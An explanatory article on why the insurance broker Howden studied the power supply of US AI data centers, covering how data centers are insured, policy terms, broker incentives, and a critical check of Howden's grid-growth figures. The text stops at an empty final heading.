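# Why insurance broker Howden analyzes AI data center power risk

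## How data centers are insured and what a broker such as Howden does

Howden is an insurance broker based in London. It advises companies on insurance and finds insurers to cover their risks, but doesn't cover those risks itself. In November 2026 it published research on the electricity supply of American data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI models and most other online services. According to *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026), an article in Fortune magazine, the main finding was that power to data centers has grown about 19% a year since 2000, while US grid capacity has grown about 2% a year.

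Insurers care about electricity because a data center without power earns nothing, and several of the policies its owner buys are meant to replace lost income. Whether they pay out depends on who bought which policy and on a few terms in the policies.

### The people in an insurance placement

In insurance, "placement" means finding insurers to take on a risk. A data center's developer or operator pays a premium, a certain cost that is much smaller than the loss it might otherwise face, and the insurer promises to pay if that loss happens. The insurer profits when premiums and the income from investing them exceed its claims and costs. A reinsurer takes a share of the insurer's losses in return for a share of the premium, which lets the insurer cover a bigger building than it could afford to cover alone.

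The broker works between the buyer and the insurers. It gathers the facts of the project, such as drawings, flood maps and the building schedule, and presents them to underwriters, the people at an insurer who decide whether to accept a risk and at what price. It also negotiates the policy wording and later helps the buyer make claims. S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* puts the total insured value of the largest data centers, meaning all the property and income insured at a site, at $20 billion to $30 billion per location. No single insurer can absorb that, so a broker or a leading insurer divides the risk among several insurers and reinsurers.

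Brokers earn a commission, a fee agreed with the buyer, or some of each. The insurer normally pays the commission out of the premium. Howden's Irish business explains in its *Commission summary* that commission generally depends on the quantity or value of what it sells, and is commonly a percentage of the premium. If a data center's premium were $3 million and the commission 10% (both numbers are invented), the broker would earn $300,000. If the site burned down a week later, the insurers and reinsurers would pay for the loss and the broker would keep its commission. The broker risks losing the client, or being sued if it left a gap in the cover.

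So a broker's income depends on how much insurance people buy, and data centers are buying a lot. S&P Global Ratings estimates that data centers could generate $10 billion of new premiums in 2026, about twice what the world's airlines and other aviation buyers pay in a year. At the invented 10% rate, brokers would earn $1 billion of that. The estimate is rough. S&P's analysts expect annual investment in data centers to pass $300 billion by 2027. *The data center construction boom*, from Allianz Commercial, a large insurer of such projects, forecasts that it will pass $1 trillion as early as the same year, so the two firms are almost certainly counting different things.

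A commission also creates a conflict of interest. The broker acts for the buyer, who wants a lower premium, but earns more when the premium is higher because the commission is a percentage of it. Competition for clients limits this conflict, and charging a flat fee instead removes it. Regulators mostly rely on disclosure. Under guidance from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), brokers who disclose commission should cover every form of pay, including shares of an insurer's profits and bonuses for sales volume.

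Howden also owns a large managing general agent, DUAL, a firm that prices and signs policies in insurers' names using authority they have delegated to it. By Howden's count, DUAL has more than 1,800 people in 21 countries. One part of the group can therefore act for a buyer while another acts for the insurers. In its *Consumer Client Agreement* (2023), Howden tells clients that it may show them policies from its own agencies and will say so when it does. It makes a similar commitment in its *Terms of Business Agreement* (2024) for cover that its UK brokers place using authority delegated by an insurer. These are standard terms for ordinary clients, and the developer of a billion-dollar site would probably negotiate its own.

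### Howden's size, data center practice and energy business

Howden began in 1994 with, by its own account, three people. It now has more than 24,000 employees in 56 countries and revenue of £3.5 billion, according to its *Sustainability Report 2025* (2026). Its accounts at Companies House, the UK's company register, show £4.23 billion. Insurance Age's *Howden reveals revenue topped £3.5bn in 2025* explains that those accounts cover 15 months because the firm moved its year-end. Howden is much smaller than the largest brokers. Marsh, a rival based in New York, had revenue of $27.0 billion in 2025, according to Snape's *Marsh ends 2025 on strong footing as revenue climbs 10%* (2026). That is about six times Howden's revenue at that year's exchange rates, though Marsh's total includes a big consulting business.

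Howden reports that its US businesses in reinsurance broking, wholesale broking (placing risks on behalf of other brokers) and underwriting, through DUAL, handle $18 billion of premiums a year, and that the US brings in more than a quarter of group revenue. It announced a US retail arm, which deals directly with the companies buying cover, only in 2025. The US operation had around 800 employees by January 2026, according to *Howden launches cyber practice as US operation reaches around 800 employees* (Thaler, 2026). A developer in Texas choosing a broker would be comparing Howden, which is new to US retail broking, with firms that have served American companies for decades.

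Howden advertises three numbers for its data center practice. All three come from *Data centre insurance*, the firm's sales page for the service, so they need to be read with some care.

The first is policy limits of up to $5 billion for data centers, a limit being the most a policy will pay. That is near the top of what anyone can buy. *Data Centres at the Core* (2026), from the law firm Clyde & Co, puts the usual ceiling for a construction project at $4 billion to $4.5 billion. The examples on Howden's page are smaller: a $1.6 billion insurance program for a very large site in the southern US and a $1.5 billion one in the south of England. Howden also notes that staff may have gained some of this experience at other employers, so the list is better evidence of what its staff can do than of how much data center business Howden has won.

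Howden's brokers "currently oversee" 275,000 megawatts of generation and storage capacity worldwide. This is presumably the combined capacity of the plants and batteries whose owners use Howden as their broker, but it is unclear whether Howden handles all of an owner's insurance or just one policy. The total is about 40 times the supply of data center space in the main US markets in 2024, which Clyde & Co put at about 6,900 megawatts.

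The last number, $50 billion of "specialty premium" placed in 2025, looks mislabeled. Specialty insurance covers unusual or complex risks such as ships, satellites and power stations. The Howden sustainability report gives the same $50 billion as gross written premium for the whole group, which also sells personal insurance and ordinary commercial policies. Both could be true only if Howden placed nothing but specialty cover, so the group-wide figure is the safer reading. Dividing Howden's £3.5 billion of revenue by that premium gives a rough estimate of what a broker earns, about nine cents per dollar of premium. The true share is lower because some of the revenue comes from pensions advice and other work.

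Howden's Natural Resources practice serves its US energy clients and, by Howden's description, combines property, casualty (liability), marine, construction, engineering and claims expertise. Its leader, Stuart Adam, has spent 34 years in the trade, working for clients including the power companies NextEra Energy, Dominion Energy and NRG. Adam's deputy, Christine Palomba, led the US power and renewables practice at the rival broker Aon, according to Howden's announcement of her hiring. Adam is also on Howden's data center team and speaks for the firm on the subject. When Howden published a report on data center risks in September 2026, Adam told Rosanes that developers often choose sites exposed to extreme weather because they offer power and space (*AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped*, 2026).

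### How power reaches the servers

Electricity usually arrives over a transmission line at 100,000 volts or more, because high voltage wastes less energy. A transformer at a substation next to the site lowers the voltage, and smaller transformers lower it again to the level the building's equipment can use, typically 480 volts in the US. The electricity then passes through switchgear, a set of very large circuit breakers, to the cooling plant and the rows of servers.

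This route has two kinds of backup. Batteries take over the instant the supply fails and can power the servers for some minutes while diesel generators start up. The generators can then run for as long as their fuel lasts. Data centers have this equipment because customers expect high reliability. Energi Media's *Power-hungry data centres force rethink on grid planning*, which reports on work by the research firm Rystad Energy, gives the standard as 99.999% availability, which allows five minutes and fifteen seconds of downtime a year. Diesel generators are meant for emergencies, though. Air-quality permits commonly cap the hours they may run, and they are not a solution for a site that has no grid connection yet.

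A developer who cannot get that connection soon enough can build a power plant on the site. Engineers call this behind-the-meter generation because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. Arshad reports that the industry's slogan for it is "bring your own power". S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand* describes it as a faster route to power while the grid expands slowly. However, it leaves the site to bear the consequences when a machine fails. The grid pools many power stations, so losing one rarely cuts power to a particular building, whereas a site that relies on its own gas turbines has only those and any spares its owner bought. The plant also has to be large. Clyde & Co compare a large data center's demand to that of 30,000 to 60,000 homes.

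### From bare site to operation

In a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center, the building, cooling and power equipment will cost $1.2 billion, excluding the chips. A tenant has agreed to pay rent of $500,000 a day once the data center opens.

Before construction starts, there is almost nothing on the site to burn, so the risks are legal and financial. A neighbor may challenge the permit, the soil may contain old pollution, or a forgotten covenant may forbid building there. Howden lists policies for each of these risks, along with surety bonds, in which a third party guarantees that a contractor will do what it promised.

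The first really large policy is construction all risks insurance, which Americans usually call builder's risk. It pays for physical damage to the unfinished works from any cause the policy does not exclude. According to Clyde & Co, common causes of loss include fire, storms, leaking water and defective concrete slabs, much as they do for an office or warehouse under construction. The losses are similar partly because the construction policy tends not to cover the most valuable contents, the servers and their graphics processing units (the chips that do most AI work). Cargo insurance covers equipment on its way to the site, such as a transformer on a ship. Other policies cover injuries to workers, harm to outsiders and mistakes in the design.

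None of those would replace the rent lost if a fire delayed the opening by six months. Delay in start-up cover replaces income lost when insured damage during construction makes a project open late. *Data centre fires are increasing risk for insurers* (Brown and Severs, 2026), written by two lawyers at the firm Kennedys, lists it among the covers that developers typically need, along with property damage and professional liability.

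Just before a data center opens, engineers commission it, running the power and cooling equipment at full load for the first time. Faults that went unnoticed during construction tend to appear at this stage, and it can be unclear whether the builder's or the operator's policy should cover them. Christian Kolbe, head of construction claims at the insurer Allianz Commercial (2026), treats testing, power, cooling and batteries as parts of one risk that an owner has to plan for from the start.

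After the handover a new set of policies begins:

- Property insurance pays to repair or replace the building and its equipment after events such as fire or a tornado.
- Equipment breakdown insurance pays when a machine fails from the inside, as when a transformer's windings short-circuit. Ordinary property policies often exclude this.
- Business interruption insurance pays for lost income and extra costs while operations are stopped or reduced.
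- Liability insurance pays when others have a claim against the owner. A fire may injure someone, or a customer may allege that an outage broke the service contract.
- Cyber insurance pays for hacking and for lost or corrupted data. Brown and Severs advise keeping it from the first day of the project to the last, because property policies commonly exclude data.

Brown and Severs, both lawyers, write that income and data losses after a data center fire typically exceed the cost of the physical damage, though they give no figures. In AI data centers, demand for power jumps up and down as the chips start and stop work together. Malik (2026), in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers*, reported that these swings make batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out. Equipment breakdown policies cover sudden failure and usually exclude gradual wear, so an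 owner whose generator fails may have to argue about whether wear was the cause.

### What a policy pays

Having the right policies does not guarantee how much they will pay out. Wilde (2026), in *Data Center Insurance Boom May Obscure Claims' Difficulty*, cautioned buyers that the growth in data center insurance is more complicated for them than for the insurers benefiting from it. Much of the complication comes from four terms, which one bad night at the invented data center can explain.

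A short circuit sets fire to the main transformer. The fire spreads to the switchgear, so neither the grid nor the diesel generators can feed the servers. Repairs cost $20 million, and the site is shut for 30 days.

The deductible is the part of each loss that the buyer bears. If repairs cost $20 million and the deductible is $1 million, the insurers pay $19 million.

The waiting period works like a deductible measured in time. The policy does not pay for the first hours or days of an interruption. The owner has lost 30 days of rent, or $15 million. With a three-day waiting period, the business interruption policy pays for 27 of those days, or $13.5 million, and it would have paid nothing for a two-day outage.

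The limit has not mattered so far, but suppose it is $500 million. If the fire had destroyed the whole $1.2 billion site, the insurers would have paid $500 million and the owner would have had to cover the other $700 million. A limit this low can be reasonable because owners and insurers work from a probable maximum loss, an estimate of the largest loss that one event could plausibly cause. On a site with several separate buildings, that estimate may be far below the total insured value.

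The fourth term is the damage trigger, which matters most in a power shortage. Most property policies cover a financial loss only if insured physical damage caused it. The burnt transformer meets that condition. If the utility instead runs short of electricity and cuts the site off for the same 30 days, and the diesel runs out, the owner again loses $15 million of rent. The standard policy pays none of it, because no equipment on the site was damaged. (This is an extreme case, chosen to keep the losses equal.) *Data center business interruption exposure starts outside the building* (Rosanes, 2026) points out that an undamaged data center can still lose days of operations. Owners can buy non-damage business interruption cover, which pays after named events such as a grid outage, but they have to ask for it and pay extra.

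### Who owns the building, the chips and the power equipment

The example had a landlord and a tenant because developers plan to build most of the largest sites that way. In this arrangement, called colocation, one company owns the building and its power and cooling equipment, and rents space to others who bring their own servers. Uptime Institute, a research and certification body for the industry, reports in *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) that colocation made up 80% of the power demand of data centers above 100 megawatts proposed in 2025. The other 20% came from cloud companies and hyperscalers, the handful of firms such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that run computing on the largest scale. Developers will not build all of the proposed sites.

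At a colocation site, the landlord usually insures the building, the transformers on its side of the meter, the batteries, the generators and the rent. The tenant insures the servers and its own income. This can leave the larger value with the tenant. Clyde & Co describes projects worth about $30 billion without the chips and as much as $60 billion with them. Sometimes the tenant leases the chips from a finance company that requires insurance of its own. The utility owns the transmission line and often the substation. If the site has its own power plant, a separate energy company may own it and sell the electricity to the landlord or the tenant under a long contract.

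A hyperscaler that builds for itself may own nearly everything on the site. It also needs the insurance market less, because it can pay for a big loss from its own funds. S&P Global Ratings expects hyperscalers to keep covering a significant share of their risk through captives, which are insurance companies that businesses set up to insure themselves.

With several owners on one site, the transformer fire leads to several claims. The landlord claims for the transformer, the switchgear and the lost rent. The tenant's servers are undamaged but were off for 30 days. The tenant's own policy covers its lost sales only if the wording counts damage to the landlord's equipment. The tenant may also demand compensation under the lease for the missing power, and the landlord would then claim on its liability insurance.

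## What Howden reported about power and why a broker would study it

Howden released three pieces of research on data centers between September and November 2026, the last of them on power. All three deal with many expensive buildings that depend on the same few things.

### From storms and war to power

The September report, *Insuring the Data Centre Supercycle*, was mostly about location. Howden compared a map of working US data centers with federal weather records and found that severe tornadoes and hailstorms had struck sites in 155 locations over ten years. Twenty of those locations held about 80% of the affected floor space, according to Rosanes. Insurers call this problem accumulation, a build-up of exposure to a single event. An insurer may find each of six policies in one Texas suburb acceptable but still struggle to pay if all six owners claim after the same storm.

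Some of that concentration would appear regardless of the weather, because data centers cluster. Howden also put the yearly revenue of the data centers in the 20 locations at about $16 billion, which Rosanes compares to the size of the global cyber insurance market. But the size of an insurance market normally means its premiums, and insuring $16 billion of revenue would cost a small fraction of that.

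The report also covered war. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and an attack also hit a third in Bahrain. These were the first known deliberate wartime attacks on commercial data centers. Ordinary property policies exclude war, so owners who want war cover have to buy it separately. Howden also counts liability among the exposures that build up across many insurance programs but aren't visible in any single one.

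In October, Howden made a similar case about Asia and the Pacific, where it saw risk concentrating in construction, power, operations and cyber, according to InsuranceAsia News' *Data centres*. It released the US power figures on or shortly before November 12, when Lisay (2026) reported them for the insurance trade in *Data center power demand is outpacing the grid tenfold*. Lisay also reported that power constraints can add up to 72 months to a data center's build time and leave gaps in its insurance.

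Fortune brought the numbers to a general audience ten days later. Besides the growth rates of 19% and 2%, Arshad gave Howden's estimate that data centers took about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025. Howden calculated that to keep that share at 5% until 2030 while growing at current rates, data centers would have to get up to 58% of their power, or roughly 110 gigawatts, from off the grid. Howden considers this unlikely. That much power would run 1,100 of the 100-megawatt data centers in the earlier example.

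### What "ten times faster" means

The claim that data center power is growing ten times as fast as the grid comes from dividing 19% by 2%, which gives 9.5. Those percentages apply to totals of very different sizes. American power plants have a generating capacity of about 1,300 gigawatts, so 2% growth adds about 26 gigawatts a year. Data centers drew about 64 gigawatts from the US grid in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026), and 19% of that is about 12 gigawatts. Grid capacity is therefore still growing by about twice as many gigawatts a year as data center demand.

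Data centers can't rely on all of this new capacity, because much of it is solar, which produces nothing at night, and homes, factories and electric cars need some of it too. If data centers keep growing at 19% a year, the demand they add each year will also rise, reaching about 25 gigawatts in 2030. That is most of the 28 gigawatts the whole grid would gain that year at 2% growth.

Two of Howden's three basic numbers are easy to confirm. US generating capacity was a little over 800 gigawatts in 2000, according to federal statistics, and growth from there to 1,300 gigawatts works out to 1.9% a year. The 5% share also fits, since 64 is about 5% of 1,300.

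The 19% figure is harder to accept. Over 25 years, growth of 19% a year multiplies the starting amount by 77 (1.19²⁵), while growth of 2% multiplies it by 1.6. If both rates are right, data centers' share of grid capacity rose about 47-fold, and a 5% share in 2025 implies about 0.1% in 2000.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center in California, publishes widely used estimates of data center electricity use. Decarbonisation Technology's *February 2026 Issue* (2026) reproduces the lab's recent series, which starts in 2014 and puts data centers at 1.9% of US electricity in 2018 and 4.4% in 2023. Running Howden's two rates backwards from 5% gives 1.7% and 3.7% for those years, a decent match.

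For 2000 the match breaks down. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency reported to Congress, with help from Berkeley Lab researchers, that data centers had used about 1.5% of the country's electricity in 2006. That was more than double the amount they used in 2000, so their share in 2000 was probably a little under 0.8%, or about seven times what Howden's rates imply. Going from 0.8% to 5% in 25 years takes growth of about 10% a year, which is half of Howden's figure. (The federal estimates are shares of electricity used, while Howden's are shares of capacity, but that difference is much too small to explain a factor of seven.)

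The gap probably comes from what each source counts as a data center. In 2000 most companies kept their servers in their own offices, and the federal estimate included those servers. The 64 gigawatts comes from 451 Research, a part of S&P Global that counts hyperscale, leased and crypto-mining sites. Howden used 451 Research's data for the revenue estimate in its September report, and its 5% share agrees with the 451 Research total, so it may well have used the same source for power. If so, part of the 19% growth is computing that moved from company offices to commercial data centers. That growth still matters to an insurer of commercial data centers, because each move creates a large building to insure. But it is weaker evidence of strain on the grid, which already powered the servers in those offices.

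Recent growth, however, has been faster than 19%. S&P Global reports that power supplied to these sites rose 25% in 2025 and has nearly tripled since 2020, a growth rate of about 24% a year.

### Where the 58% comes from

The second calculation needs only the growth rates. Suppose data centers drew 100 megawatts in 2025, all from the grid. At 19% a year they need 239 megawatts by 2030. The grid grows by 2% a year, so a constant share of it supplies 110 megawatts. The other 129 megawatts, or 54% of the total, has to come from somewhere else. As a formula:

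off-grid share = 1 − (1.02 / 1.19)⁵ ≈ 54%

Rounding in the published growth rates could lift the result to about 56%, but Howden's figure of 58% requires data center growth of about 21% a year. Howden may have used a more recent growth rate than its 25-year average, which would fit Arshad's phrase "current growth rates". The words "up to" also suggest that 58% is the top of a range.

If 110 gigawatts is 58% of the total, the total is about 190 gigawatts, nearly three times the 64 gigawatts of 2025, and the grid would supply the other 80. Growth of 21% a year would reach 190 gigawatts only if it started from about 72, so Howden either began with a somewhat higher number than S&P Global's or mixed figures from more than one source.

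The assumption that the share stays at 5% matters more than these small mismatches. No regulator has set such a limit, and a utility that connects a new data center does not check what the national share will be afterwards. If data centers grew at 19% and took all their power from the grid, their share of its capacity would rise to about 11%. The 58% figure is best read as how much power would have to come from elsewhere to keep their share at 5%.

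There are political reasons to ask the question. Arshad reports that voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3, 2026. Arshad also describes a study by Cornell University researchers Cheng Feng and Fengqi You, who found that data centers on four US grids paid only 38% of the infrastructure costs tied to their growth in 2025. If households refuse to pay the rest, data centers may end up with something like a fixed share of the grid, even if no one plans it.

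Still, Howden is right to doubt its own scenario. Building 110 gigawatts in five years means building 22 gigawatts a year. Orders for large gas turbines totaled 14 gigawatts in 2024, a 20-year high, according to S&P Global. Manufacturers have taken many more orders since, but most of those turbines will start running in the late 2020s or early 2030s. S&P Global counts 180 gigawatts of planned power plants next to data centers and expects only about 50 gigawatts of that capacity within five years.

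A more probable outcome is somewhere in between. S&P Global (2026) expects US data center capacity to grow from 62 gigawatts in March 2026 to 152 gigawatts by 2030, with on-site power meeting about a quarter of the new demand, or around 22 gigawatts. That is a fifth of Howden's 110 gigawatts. The grid would have to supply the remaining 130 gigawatts, or about 9% of its capacity if that capacity keeps growing by 2% a year.

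### How the total compares with other forecasts

Forecasters publish figures for both capacity and consumption, which are easy to confuse. Capacity, in gigawatts, is the most power a data center can draw at one moment, and it determines how big the wires and power plants must be. Consumption, in terawatt-hours, is the energy used over a year. A 100-megawatt data center running at full power all year would use 0.88 terawatt-hours, but few do. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* puts US consumption at 366 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 42 gigawatts. That is about two thirds of the 64 gigawatts of grid power that the same research group reports.

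| Source | What it measures | US data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Arshad, on Howden's scenario | Capacity | About 190 GW in 2030 (implied) |
| McKinsey | Capacity | About 120 GW added by 2030 |
| S&P Global | Capacity | 152 GW by 2030 |
| Briefly, on BloombergNEF | Capacity | 106 GW by 2035 |
| S&P Global | Consumption | 728 TWh by 2030 |
| Bain | Consumption | 409 TWh by 2030 |
| Rabobank | Consumption | About 300 TWh added by 2030 |
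| EPRI | Share of consumption | 9% to 17% in 2030 |
| Berkeley Lab | Share of consumption | 6.7% to 12% in 2028 |

Howden's implied total is at the high end of forecasts, as is McKinsey's. McKinsey's *Powering AI* forecasts 120 gigawatts of new demand if current momentum continues. Added to the 64 gigawatts of 2025, that makes 184. The research firm BloombergNEF forecasts far less, 106 gigawatts, even though its date of 2035 is five years later, according to Briefly's *US data center power demand forecast to hit 106GW by 2035*. The consulting firm Bain forecasts 163 gigawatts by 2030 for the entire world, which is less than Howden's scenario implies for the US alone.

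At the same two-thirds rate of use, 190 gigawatts would be about 1,100 terawatt-hours a year. If total US consumption reaches 4,700 terawatt-hours by 2030, data centers would use about 23% of it, well above the range given by EPRI, a research institute that utilities fund. On the same assumption, S&P Global's 728 terawatt-hours is near the top of EPRI's range, and Bain's 409 is roughly at the bottom.

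Much of the disagreement is about how much electricity US data centers use now. Bain describes its 409 terawatt-hours as a doubling, which implies current use of about 200. S&P Global's figure for 2025 is 366. With starting estimates that far apart, their 2030 forecasts would differ even if both expected the same growth.

Demand forecasts have also been badly wrong before. Arup, an engineering firm, recalls that in 1999 Forbes called it reasonable to project that half the electric grid would power the internet economy within a decade. Data centers' share was 4.4% in 2023. In July 1983 a public power agency in Washington State announced that it could not pay $2.25 billion it owed on bonds. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) attributes this default, which it calls the largest public bond failure in US history,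 to an inaccurate forecast of electricity demand.

Something similar could happen now, because developers often ask several utilities to power the same project and build wherever they get power first. McKinsey found that requests for large connections total nine times the demand it expects from data centers by 2030. Even the contracted and high-confidence projects come to about twice that demand. A forecast based on requests will therefore be far too high. But recent forecasts have mostly been too low. BloombergNEF's forecast of 106 gigawatts was 36% above the one it made seven months earlier, and S&P Global describes demand as exceeding some of the most bullish predictions.

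The shortage does not depend on which forecast is right. Quartz (2026) reports that NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found an elevated or high risk of insufficient supply in 13 of its 23 areas over the next five years. NERC also expects new data centers to cause most of the growth in demand over the next ten years. Bain expects enough energy to meet demand, though it calls access to power the "gatekeeper" of growth. S&P Global expects the shortage to be worst through 2028 and 2029, after which supply should begin to catch up. It forecasts 55 to 65 gigawatts of new gas plants on the grid between 2025 and 2030, about double its earlier forecast. These plants would provide almost half of the 135 gigawatts that 2% annual growth implies over five years, and solar farms and batteries would add more.

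Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, doubts that widespread blackouts will be the most immediate result. He told Fortune (2026) that utilities generally refuse to connect customers they cannot reliably serve. Data centers may instead wait years for full service, or accept a provisional connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is under strain. An insurance buyer is therefore likelier to lose money from a late opening or a planned interruption, both of which can happen without physical damage.

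### Howden's reasons for studying power

Howden says it studies these risks because its clients and their insurers should know about them early. When the September report came out, Adam, the head of its US energy practice, told Rosanes that the people who build, finance and insure a data center should know about its new exposures well before construction starts. Howden makes the same argument on its sales page for data centers, where it offers to help with due diligence before anyone buys a policy, to avoid gaps in cover and to make projects more acceptable to banks.

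This is plausible, if incomplete. A developer may have to choose between a site that gets a grid connection in 2031 and one that can open in 2028 if the developer builds a gas plant. The second site needs insurance for a power station as well as a data center, and a bank may want to see that insurance before it lends. A broker who understands the power supply can estimate the cost of insurance before the developer buys the land, and can help much more than one who learns of the gas plant a month before construction.

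Looking for gaps in cover also protects the broker. If an owner learns only after a power cut that the standard policy pays nothing without physical damage, they may sue the broker for not mentioning it. Research on power shortages gives brokers a reason to raise the subject with every client and a record that they did so.

It is safe to assume that Howden also wants the research to bring in business, though it does not say so. Its new US retail arm has to win clients from established rivals. Howden has also been hiring for its US energy practice, including renewables and energy property brokers, as well as surety and claims specialists, and their salaries have to come from new commissions and fees. A figure that Fortune repeats is cheap advertising to companies that might hire Howden.

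Power is an especially useful subject for this purpose because the shortage can lead a data center owner to build a power plant, which also needs insurance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the owner of the 100-megawatt data center builds a gas plant for $200 million and pays 0.5% of its value each year to insure it. That is $1 million a year in new premium. At a 10% commission, the broker earns another $100,000 a year for as long as the plant runs and the client stays. Few data center specialists know how to insure a power station, but Adam's team does it for a living.

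The firm links its research to sales more openly elsewhere. Howden's *Is the surging data center demand reshaping how businesses look at environmental liability coverage* begins with the growth of data centers, describes the pollution risks of building and running them, and then recommends environmental insurance, which the firm calls one of the most underused kinds of cover.

Insurers are the other audience for Howden's analysis, because a broker cannot place a policy that no one will underwrite, and underwriters tend to hold back from risks they can't measure. In its September research, Howden argued that investors in catastrophe bonds and similar products were well placed to take on some of the storm risk from data centers (Willard, 2026, *Capital markets, ILS well-structured to absorb data centre nat cat risks*). Howden's reinsurance brokers could earn fees for arranging such deals.

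Aon, one of the largest brokers, has approached reinsurers in the same way, with a larger estimate. It estimated that data centers could generate $134 billion of premiums between 2026 and 2030, according to The Royal Gazette's *Data centres flagged as $134bn reinsurance growth opportunity, Aon says*. S&P Global Ratings, which earns no commission on insurance, estimated $10 billion for 2026. Premiums would have to grow by about 50% a year from that level to reach Aon's five-year total. The two firms may be counting different policies, but the higher estimate came from Aon, which is trying to interest reinsurers in the business.

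### What other brokers have published

Howden was late to the subject of power for data centers. At least four of its rivals have also published reports on it, and their conclusions largely match Howden's and each other's.

Marsh focuses on timing, saying that a developer can build a data center in 12 to 18 months, while the grid upgrades to serve it often take five to seven years. Kathryn Burke, who leads growth in US energy and power at Marsh, told Fortune that 50% to 60% of projects would probably miss the one-to-two-year timelines developers are counting on. Gallagher, in a September 2026 report, calls access to power the largest single constraint on growth. It says developers now often consider power before the risk of natural catastrophes, which is close to what Adam said about sites in storm-prone areas. It also argues that existing insurance is poorly suited to power interruptions.

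Brown & Brown's *Powering the Future of Digital Infrastructure* focuses more on what happens after a data center stops relying on the grid. Whoever runs the on-site plant becomes what the paper calls a "quasi-utility" and takes on risks that power companies used to carry. In a separate market outlook, summarized in Captive International's *Data centres create complex challenge with hybrid risks* (2026), Brown & Brown describes the source of a data center's power as a major influence on whether insurers will cover the center and at what price.

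Aon's *Securing Power* (2025) has the plainest sales pitch. One of its three main lessons is that working with a broker who specializes in data centers is "essential". Most energy analysts would accept the other two, that demand will nearly triple by 2030 and that access to power is now a strategic priority.

Howden's research differs from these mainly in its long time span and its 58% scenario, which gave journalists something new to report. The agreement among the five firms adds only a little to the evidence, because they compete for the same clients, have the same reasons to discuss power, and probably read many of the same forecasts.

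Support from outside the insurance trade is more convincing. Rabobank, a lender, estimates that a grid connection takes 36 to 84 months, while building a data center takes 12 to 24. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a study of climate and grid policy published on November 11, the day before Lisay's article, also found that grid delays were holding up projects in the US and Europe, and that developers were planning their own gas plants in response. The study focused on emissions and recommended better rules for connecting to the grid. Rabobank finances energy projects and BloombergNEF sells energy research, so both have commercial interests too, but neither depends on how much insurance a data center buys.

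### Whether the commercial interest makes the figures less reliable

The fact that Howden profits from insurance doesn't show whether any particular number is wrong. The 2% and the 5% agree with public data, and the 58% follows roughly from the growth rates. Only the 19% looks doubtful as a measure of all data centers, and a choice about what to count could explain that as well as salesmanship could. Howden also called its most dramatic scenario unlikely, a caveat that a firm trying to frighten customers could easily have left out.

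A broker's interest shows more in what it chooses to emphasize. The same data support the statement that the US grid adds about twice as many gigawatts each year as data centers do, but a ratio of ten to one is a much better way to introduce a conversation about insurance. Choosing a fixed 5% share has a similar effect, because it turns a rising load on the grid into a very large number of private power plants that would each need insurance.

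Brokers sometimes publish findings that would lead clients to buy less cover. In July 2026 Willis, another large broker, reported that many firms may be securing cover "beyond their actual exposure", according to InsuranceERM's *Data centre insurance capacity hits $15bn but fresh cedant approach needed* (2026). A client who acted on this would buy lower limits and pay a smaller premium. Willis also benefits from the finding because brokers sell the service of measuring exposure, but the finding reduces its commission, which a warning about power shortages would not do.

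Exaggerating the power risk also has limited value to a broker. A developer who thinks the risk is large will buy more cover, but an insurer who thinks so will charge more for it, lower the limit or decline. Both can read Howden's report, so overstating the risk to developers could also make cover harder to arrange.

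## How construction insurance treats power that arrives late

Construction policies also usually require damage before they pay, and late power seldom meets that requirement. A utility may fall behind on its studies, wait for a transformer or fail to get permission for a line without anything being damaged.

### Why the building is ready first

A developer can start on a building as soon as it has land, permits and money. Getting power takes longer, and other companies do most of the work. The developer asks the utility for a certain number of megawatts. The utility's engineers model whether the existing lines and substations could carry that load on the busiest day of the year, even if a line failed. A large request also affects the wider transmission network, so the regional grid operator may need to study it too. If the network needs new equipment, the developer and the utility agree who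 will pay, and the developer usually puts down a deposit. The utility then designs the upgrade, acquires land for any new line, orders a transformer and builds the substation.

The studies are slow partly because each result depends on which earlier applicants go ahead. Many drop out, and engineers may then have to redo their work. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers, estimates that about 311 of the 410 gigawatts requested from the Texas grid operator will never become real capacity, according to *美国数据中心建设放缓恐慌被指误判* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Texas is trying to speed up the studies by handling requests in batches, but BloombergNEF has seen no evidence yet that this helps.

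Gramlich, the Grid Strategies president, told Fortune that utilities also lost the habit of building during roughly 25 years of little growth in demand, as Arshad reported.

Nearly all estimates of the wait run to years. The property firm JLL puts the average at more than four years in the main data center markets. Hilco Global (2026), a financial services firm, gives five to seven years for a first connection and five to ten years or more for new transmission. Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026) reports that in late 2025 AEP Ohio, which serves much of central Ohio, told its regional grid operator that it could not reliably serve any of 13 gigawatts of new data center load until the last quarter of 2031.

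There are also queues for equipment. The table combines some of these estimates with figures from Allianz Commercial and from *The Great Power Up*, an overview of the power shortage by the law firm Foley & Lardner.

| Item | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 36 to 84 months | Rabobank |
| Grid connection | 60 to 84 months | Hilco Global |
| Large power transformer | 12 to 36 months | Foley & Lardner |
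| Transformer | Up to 50 weeks | Allianz Commercial |
| Switchgear | Up to 80 weeks | Allianz Commercial |
| Large gas turbine | 24 to 48 months | Foley & Lardner |
| Large gas turbine | 36 to 84 months | Rabobank |
| Gas engine | 12 to 24 months | Rabobank |

Clyde & Co estimates waits of up to eight years for turbines. The estimates probably vary with the size of the machine and whether the buyer reserved a factory slot. A developer can shorten some of these waits by ordering switchgear before construction starts, but it can do much less about the wait for a substation that the utility owns.

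### Howden's figure of 72 months

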